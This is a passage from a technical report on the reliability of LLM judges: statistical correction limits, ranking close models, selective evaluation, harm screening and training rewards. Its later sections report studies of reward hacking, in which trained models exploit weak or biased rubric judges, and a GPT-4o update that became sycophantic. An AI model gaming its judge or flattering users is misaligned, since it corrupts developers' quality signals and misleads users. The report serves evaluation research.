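The theorem assumes pass-or-fail scores, randomly chosen human labels and an unbiased method of correction. Relaxing these assumptions usually helps only a little. Dorner and colleagues prove that, under a similar condition, the factor-of-two limit still applies to PPI when the judge reports a probability instead of a verdict. In their tests, dividing the answers into groups and correcting each group separately rarely gave more than a factor of two on leading models. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) restrict the judge's error rates to a plausible range, accepting a small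 bias in return for less noise. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or 30% when they also grouped answers by the judge's confidence. If noise accounts for most of the error, those gains are equivalent to having roughly 10% and 43% more labels.

The most promising way around the limit is to use a judge more accurate than the model. If the judge makes half as many mistakes, the ceiling rises from two to four. Such a judge is possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when the developer is testing a small, cheap model. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, pass-or-fail verdicts exceeded a factor of two only when leading 2024 models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Judges have improved since then, but so have the models they grade, and the limit depends on their relative accuracy.

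### Judges can rank widely spaced models well

Raw scores can still rank models well when the models differ widely in quality. AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses an LLM judge, has a reported rank correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) cites research on conversational systems in which the rankings matched perfectly even though agreement on individual labels was as low as 0.12.

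Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, explain how weak agreement can produce a good ranking. They use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise choices into a ranking, which gives each item a strength $\theta$ and sets the probability that item $i$ beats item $j$ at

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

If two items have nearly equal strength, the result is close to a coin flip, and a wrong verdict barely affects the ranking. A wrong verdict on a very unequal pair distorts the ranking much more. Brocai and Becker simulated judges that all matched 60% of human choices but erred on different pairs. The rankings got worse as more of the errors fell on unequal pairs.

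Brocai and Becker found a similar pattern when six small models compared school texts for readability. Gemma 3 4B chose the same text in both orders only 22% of the time, while GPT-5.4 nano did so 78% of the time. Yet their rankings correlated almost equally with the teachers' ranking, at 0.68 and 0.69. Across all the models and a second set of student essays, consistency on the most unequal pairs was a strong predictor of ranking accuracy, but consistency on the closest pairs was not. The study ranked texts rather than AI models, and Brocai and Becker acknowledge that close pairs matter more on a leaderboard where the top models have similar scores.

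### The ranking gets worse when models are close

Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, tested popular benchmarks on those close pairs. They compared each benchmark's ranking with Chatbot Arena's using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. They then repeated the calculation using only pairs with close benchmark scores.

| Benchmark | All pairs | Less than 10 points apart | Less than 5 points apart | Less than 2 points apart |
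|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.87 means the two rankings order about 93% of pairs the same way. A tau of 0.20 means they agree on about 60%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Xu and colleagues chose two points because recent papers reported improvements of about that size on these benchmarks. Many of those papers compared versions of the same base model, so they relied on the judge where it was least reliable. On MT-Bench, where the usual improvement was about half a point, tau fell from 0.79 for all pairs to 0.35 for models less than half a point apart.

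Chance, as well as judge bias, could contribute to the drop. With AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, the difference between two models' win rates has a standard error of up to about 2.5 points, so even an unbiased judge would often put models two points apart in the wrong order. Chatbot Arena's own ranking is also less certain for models that are close. More prompts and votes would reduce these errors, but not judge bias.

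Rankings also depend on which opponents the models face. AlpacaEval compares every model with one reference model, while Chatbot Arena compares many different pairs. When Xu and colleagues ranked models using only the human votes from comparisons with a single reference model, tau with the full Arena ranking was between 0.40 and 0.58. Those rankings used fewer votes, which explains some of the difference, but all the votes came from humans, so an LLM judge can't have caused it.

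A high correlation can therefore depend on which models a researcher includes. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), which examines judges of search results, points out that adding systems of widely varying quality raises the correlation even if the judge can't tell the best ones apart.

### The same models under five judges

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested recent judges on 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons between nine models from 2025. Each comparison had one human vote, and the votes showed a statistically clear winner for 23 pairs of models. The judges saw each pair of answers in both orders.

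| Judge | Kappa with individual votes | Pairs ranked in the voters' order (of 36) | Clear pairs: right | Clear pairs: wrong | Clear pairs: no significant winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 34 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 34 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 30 | 17 | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 30 | 15 | 2 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 21 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

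Flash-Lite and Haiku agreed only weakly with individual votes but ranked the models almost exactly as the voters did. A single vote reflects one person's taste, and differences in taste average out over many comparisons. With 25 verdicts, each judge reliably found the voters' preferred model in 22 of the 23 clear pairs, while people needed at least 50 votes for eight of them.

Luna's errors did not average out, and collecting more verdicts from a biased judge only makes the wrong answer look more certain. On a scale from 0 to 1, Luna scored Anthropic's models 0.25 higher than the voters did and Google's 0.11 lower. In 16 of the 23 clear pairs, it did not reliably favour the voters' choice at any sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts.

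Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, so it might do better with other settings. The votes also measure what users prefer, which may not be the more accurate answer, so the larger Claude models may have had good reasons to disagree with voters. But a developer who wants to predict user preferences would have done better with either of the two cheap judges, and couldn't have known that without human votes. Checking one judge against another would have helped only partly, because Flash-Lite and Haiku, which come from different companies, agreed on all 23 clear pairs, including the one both got wrong.

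Developers can also try to remove a bias by changing the judge's prompt, but this may make the judge worse at telling similar outputs apart. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, told judges to ignore citations, which had led them to favour worse answers. The strictest instructions eliminated those errors, and the judges still chose correct answers over wrong ones at least 93% of the time. But when both answers were correct and one had a more complete chain of evidence, the judges began to rate them as tied. Human annotators had agreed that the more complete answer was better in 91 of 100 such pairs. Removing the citations in a separate step before judging largely avoided the problem.

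### When corrections fail

Statistical correction can also make comparisons between models worse. To save on labelling, a developer might measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity on one model's answers and use them to correct every model's scores. Suppose Lee and colleagues' judge rejects 70% of model A's bad answers but only 60% of model B's, because B's mistakes are more convincing. The true scores are 50% for A and 48% for B.

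| | True score | Judge's score | Corrected with A's error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Model B | 48% | 64% | 56.7% |

B's false lead grows from 4 points to 6.7 because the correction divides every difference by $q_0+q_1-1$, known as Youden's $J$. $J$ is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. Here $J$ is 0.6, so the correction multiplies the remaining bias by about 1.67. If $J$ were 0.2, it would multiply the bias by 5.

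Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this failure in real data. The paper compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology and mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead when Mistral Large was the judge, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 points | +0.3 points |
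| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Separate error rates for each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, with labels for each model | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, the raw scores ranked the wrong model first, and correcting them with shared error rates more than doubled the mistake. Measuring the error rates separately removed the false certainty but made the interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ ranked the right model first but exaggerated its lead. PPI is unbiased over repeated random samples, so the labelled questions in this test were probably not typical of the rest.

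Fiedler recommends that developers estimate $J$ separately for each model before they trust a correction. This check would have given a clear warning in biology, where $J$ was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. It would not have done so in mathematics, where the values were 0.40 and 0.52, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Yet the shared correction still made one model look clearly better in mathematics, when the two were almost tied.

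To compare models that are nearly tied, a developer therefore needs human labels for each of them. Suppose two models score about 90%, and the developer wants to measure the difference to within two points. Without a judge, that takes about 1,700 human labels per model if the two models answer different questions. A judge with evenly split errors and 95% agreement would reduce this to about 830, and one with 99% agreement to about 190.

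## Is near-complete agreement enough for single decisions and for training?

An LLM judge's errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a model's average score. But when each verdict decides what happens to one output, blocking a harmless answer doesn't make up for letting a harmful one through.

### Rare failures

Suppose a judge screens 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful. It catches 90% of the harmful ones and clears 98% of the rest.

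| | Judge raises an alarm | Judge clears the output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| **Harmless** | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| **Total** | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The judge is right about 9,792 of 10,000 outputs, a raw agreement of 97.9%. But only 90 of its 288 alarms (31%) are correct, and it misses 10 of the 100 harmful outputs. A judge that cleared every output would have 99% agreement and catch no harmful ones. Kappa correctly ranks the first judge higher, at 0.46 versus 0, but it doesn't show whether ten misses are acceptable.

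Most of the alarms are false because harmful outputs are so rare. If a share $h$ of outputs is harmful, and the judge catches a share $d$ of those and raises false alarms on a share $f$ of the others, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{hd}{hd + (1-h)f}$$

A developer who tested the same judge on a set that was half harmful would find that 98% of its alarms were right.

The accuracy a judge needs depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose missing a harmful output is $k$ times as bad as a false alarm. Using the judge is better than clearing every output if $(1-h)f < hdk$, and better than blocking every output if $h(1-d)k < (1-h)(1-f)$. The judge above meets both conditions when $k$ is between about 2.2 and 970. Outside that range, the developer would do better to clear everything or block everything.

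| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | To beat clearing everything, a judge that catches 90% needs a false-alarm rate below | To beat blocking everything, a judge with 2% false alarms must catch more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | No minimum |
| 10 | 9.1% | No minimum |
| 1,000 | No limit | 90.3% |
| 10,000 | No limit | 99.0% |

If people review all 288 alarms, they can correct the false ones while reading only 3% of the outputs. They won't find the ten misses, because nobody reads the outputs the judge clears. Even a random sample of 300 cleared outputs has a 73% chance of containing none of the misses. Measuring the 90% figure to within about six points takes 100 harmful outputs, and a developer sampling at random would have to label 10,000 outputs to find that many.

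### Accepting only confident verdicts

People can't review everything, but they can take the cases on which a judge is unsure. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, attach a statistical guarantee to this approach, which they call selective evaluation. The developer chooses a tolerable rate of disagreement with people, such as 10%, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Have people label a random sample of a few hundred cases, the calibration set.
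2. Run the judge on these cases and record its verdict and its confidence on each.
3. Start with a very strict confidence threshold, and count how many verdicts above it disagree with the human labels.
4. Calculate the highest true disagreement rate that is still plausible given that count.
5. Lower the threshold in small steps, and stop before this upper limit exceeds 10%.
6. On new cases, accept the verdicts above the threshold and pass the rest to a stronger judge or to people.

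If $n$ verdicts are above the threshold and $k$ of them disagree with people, the upper limit is

$$\hat{R}^+ = \sup\left\{R : P(\mathrm{Bin}(n,R) \le k) \ge \delta\right\}$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted risk of a misleading calibration set, usually 0.1. With 16 disagreements among 200 verdicts, the observed rate is 8% but the limit is about 11%, so the threshold is too low. With 12 disagreements, the limit is just under 9% and the threshold is acceptable. For at least 90% of the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn, the accepted verdicts will then agree with people at least 90% of the time.

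The allowance for chance is important. A simpler method, without this allowance, chooses a threshold at which disagreement on the calibration set is below 10%. When Jung and colleagues tried that method with GPT-4 on summaries of online posts, it missed the target in more than half of 1,000 random splits of the data.

The guarantee does not extend to coverage, the share of cases on which the judge gives a verdict. Coverage depends on how well the judge's confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. To measure confidence better, Jung and colleagues prompted each model five times, each time with examples of a different person's choices, and averaged the results. On one set of chat answers, this cut GPT-4's calibration error (the typical gap between confidence and accuracy) from 0.22 to 0.10. Examples with random labels cut it to 0.11, so most of the benefit seems to come from averaging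 over varied prompts rather than from imitating real people.

They then used a chain of three judges, from the cheap Mistral 7B to GPT-4, and left a case without a verdict if none was confident enough.

| Material | Target agreement | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of online posts | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot Arena answers | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Auto-J chat answers | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% |

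GPT-4 on its own agreed with people on 77.8% of the Chatbot Arena pairs and 63.2% of the Auto-J pairs, so selection raised agreement considerably. But a developer with a million pairs of summaries would get about 557,000 verdicts, up to 56,000 of which could disagree with people, and no verdict on the other 443,000 pairs. On Chatbot Arena, the version in the table cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once per pair. A version with one prompt instead of five cost a third less than GPT-4 and still covered 60.9% of the pairs.

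Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, use a less cautious rule. They show the judge each pair in both orders and average the two probabilities. Uncertainty is highest when that average is near 50%. For a 10% target, they pick the loosest threshold at which the number of errors on the calibration set is at least one below a tenth of the accepted verdicts. If the judge accepts 500 verdicts, 49 may be wrong, whereas Jung and colleagues' limit would allow only about 40. The guarantee is weaker, however, because it holds only on average over many possible calibration sets. The average error over 1,000 random splits was 9.7% to 9.9%, so many individual splits probably exceeded 10%.

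| Judge | Coverage on MT-Bench | Coverage on RewardBench | Coverage on Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.6% | 59.4% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.4% | 89.2% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 50.2% | 98.3% | 55.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.3% | 93.5% | 58.3% |

A stricter error target can leave the judge deciding very few items. At a 5% error rate on MT-Bench, coverage fell to 1.8% for the smallest judge and 7.2% for the largest. These are older models, but the agreement ceiling would also limit a newer judge's coverage on items where people disagree.

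### Human disagreement and the judge's own ignorance

A judge can be unsure because people disagree about a case, or because it can't predict what they would say. Human labels reduce only the second kind of uncertainty. Lail separates the two by treating the judge's predicted split as equivalent to a few human labels and then adding the real ones. Suppose the prediction counts as five labels, which is about what Lail found on ChaosNLI. Two items both have an estimated split of 50 to 50, but one has no human labels and the other has ten, evenly divided. One more "yes" would move the first estimate to 58% and the second to only 53%, so a new label is more useful on the first item.

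Lail tested the method on 500 three-sided dice with known biases, which GPT-5.6 Terra had to assess from written descriptions. The estimate of the judge's ignorance had a rank correlation of 0.66 with its actual error and 0.08 with the true spread of the rolls, so it measured the judge's ignorance rather than the randomness of the dice. The judge's stated confidence was a poor guide to its ignorance, averaging 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information and 15 when the description allowed an almost perfect prediction.

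The practical gain is less certain. When Lail picked a tenth of the ChaosNLI items for an extra label, choosing those with the highest epistemic uncertainty (the judge's uncertainty from lack of knowledge) removed 83% more error than choosing by total uncertainty. But choosing the items with the fewest labels removed nearly as much error, 14.3 units compared with 15.0.

The distinction still affects what a developer should do with a case the judge declines. If the judge lacks the relevant knowledge, one competent person can often settle it. If people disagree, another label only adds another opinion, and whoever is responsible for the rubric has to decide.

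### What the guarantees assume

Both guarantees require future cases to resemble those in the calibration set. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this condition by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and judging answers from others. The method still met its target in more than 90% of runs, although coverage at the 85% target fell from 63% to 55%. All the answers came from the same collection of user conversations, so the test doesn't show what happens when the task changes or when people adapt to the judge. A developer who changes the judge's model or prompt also has to recalibrate it.

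Both guarantees apply to the average accepted verdict, so they offer little protection against rare harms. In the screening example, 99.9% of the judge's "clear" verdicts are right. A rule that accepted only those verdicts would easily meet a 99% target, but 10 of the 100 harmful outputs would still get through. The developer needs a separate limit on the share of harmful outputs missed, which requires a calibration set of harmful outputs. If the judge catches all of 59 randomly chosen harmful outputs, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 5% of outputs like them.

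### Training against a judge

Training a model on a judge's scores changes the answers the judge is given. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, the judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Answers the judge overrates therefore become more common.

A small disagreement on ordinary outputs can grow quickly when a developer optimizes for the judge's score. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are of a bad kind that the judge scores above everything else, and the judge is right about the other 99%. If the developer has the model write 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that answer will be bad about 63% of the time ($1 - 0.99^{100}$).

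Random errors do less harm. If a judge's score equals an answer's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions, the real share of any gain in score is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

If the error variance is a quarter of the quality variance, an answer that scores ten points above average is, on average, eight points better than average. Choosing higher-scoring answers would then always help, but by less than the difference in scores.

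Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that real optimisation goes worse than this. They worked with reward models, which are networks trained to predict human preferences. One large reward model stood in for people, and smaller ones learned to imitate it. As they optimised a language model against a small reward model, the large one's score first rose and then fell. When they kept the best of $n$ answers, the large model's score followed

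$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the small reward model. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, with a height of $\alpha^2/4\beta$, so halving $\beta$ doubles both the safe distance and the greatest possible gain. Reinforcement learning produced the same rise and fall with a slightly different formula.

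More human preference data raises the peak, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and found that the best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number. If the gain is proportional to that square root, 500 times as much data raises the gain by only about 40%.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) that a sufficiently low expected error in a reward model guarantees a good training result, even in the worst case. However, a reward model with a low error on ordinary data can still lead to a badly behaved model, mainly because optimisation changes the data. Near-complete agreement can therefore be enough for training, but the standard may be far stricter than the one for ordinary evaluation. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) adds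 that accuracy on the best outputs matters most, because training moves the model towards them. A judge that reliably tells poor answers from average ones may be no use for telling good answers from excellent ones.

### Measurements with rubric-based judges

Developers now often train models with an LLM judge that checks each answer against a list of criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way, using either a weak or a strong judge. At regular intervals, they calculated what share of the criteria that the judge had just begun to mark as met were unanimously rejected by a panel of three leading LLMs.

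| Training judge and subject | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The starting figures partly reflect the judges' ordinary mistakes, so the rise is better evidence that training exploited the weak judge. Even the difference between 83% and 92% agreement affected the results of training. On HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

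Even the strong judge did not ensure better answers overall. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it applied the medical rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it judged without them. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and under 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. HealthBench has a similar though smaller imbalance, so its rising score may overstate the improvement. The panel might also be biased against long answers, as several 2026 judges are, and the researchers did not ask people which answers they preferred.

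Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) saw the same split between judges in *Rubric Dropout* while training an 8-billion-parameter model. On difficult medical questions, the judge used for training gave scores that rose to 72%, while a stronger judge's scores peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. If the stronger judge had only been stricter by a constant amount, its scores would have been lower but would have kept rising. On science questions, the stronger judge's scores fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

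Their remedy leaves out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single criterion counts every time. With this change, the final science score was about 53% instead of 46%, still far below the peak. Stopping the ordinary training near step 200 would have given a higher score. A developer can find that point only with an independent measure of quality. Yang and colleagues used a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much per word as the training judge, so they ran it only every 20 steps.

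It is hard to prove that a judge's bias caused such a decline, because a real judge has many biases at once. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by adding a known bias to a judge and tracking its original score separately. In six of eight settings, the biased score kept climbing while the original one stalled or fell. The scores began to diverge anywhere from step 68 to step 478, so a short trial run could easily miss the problem. In the other two settings, the model never exploited the bias during training.

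False passes therefore matter more in training than an overall agreement figure suggests. Failing some good answers slows the model's progress, but passing bad ones trains it to produce more of them. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) measures the gap between a judge's rubric and the true reward by the false-pass rate.

A judge that agreed perfectly with human ratings would still be dangerous if the ratings rewarded the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. The training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this reward, together with other changes, weakened the signal that had limited flattery. A judge that reproduced those ratings exactly would have had the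 same effect.

### Matching the check to the use

The GPT-4o update also shows why good scores are not enough to justify a release. The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a small user trial. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update anyway. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good.

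*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) recommends treating a judge's verdict as advice in day-to-day development. Wahi spent months running systems that automatically rewrite prompts, mostly for contract review, to raise a judge's score. Wahi now makes the final decision on each change with simple mechanical checks, and uses a fixed set of held-out cases to test whether an improvement carries over to other material. This is one engineer's experience with test sets of 9 to 100 cases, but the precautions take little effort.

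Every use also needs some human labels to show that the judge is good enough. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reduce the number needed. The method draws 20 random subsets of the cases and selects the one on which the judge's agreement with other LLMs is closest to its agreement with them over the whole set. People then label that subset. This gave the same precision as random selection with about a third fewer labels. The method also beat random selection in 65% of comparisons when used to decide whether a judge met a required standard. It works only if the judge's agreement with other LLMs varies across subsets in much the same way as its agreement with people, which may not be the case if the LLMs make the same errors.

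The table applies these findings to five common uses. The advice on moderation is based on the screening arithmetic and on selective judging. Jung et al. and Badshah et al. tested selective judging on choices between two answers, not on screening outputs one at a time.

| Use | Error that matters most | Check it needs | When people must stay involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development feedback | A wrong verdict that leads the developer to fix the wrong thing | Reading a sample of verdicts, with mechanical checks wherever a rule can settle the matter | When the criteria change, or when the judge and a mechanical check conflict |
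| Regression testing (checking that a new version has not broken anything) | A new fault that the judge passes | A fixed judge and a fixed set of labelled cases, including past failures | When a result changes unexpectedly, or when new kinds of output appear |
| Release decisions | A serious fault that no test covers, or a bias towards one version | Fresh human labels for each version, expert testing and a small trial with users | Always, with the power to block a release despite good scores |
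| Moderation | Missed harm or false alarms, depending on their costs | Both error rates, measured on a realistic mix of cases, and regular human checks of cleared outputs | On low-confidence cases, on appeals, and wherever a single miss could do serious damage |
| Training reward | Bad outputs that the judge overrates, especially among its highest scores | A stronger, independent judge and human labels on the model's latest outputs | At regular points during training, to decide when to stop or revise the rubric |
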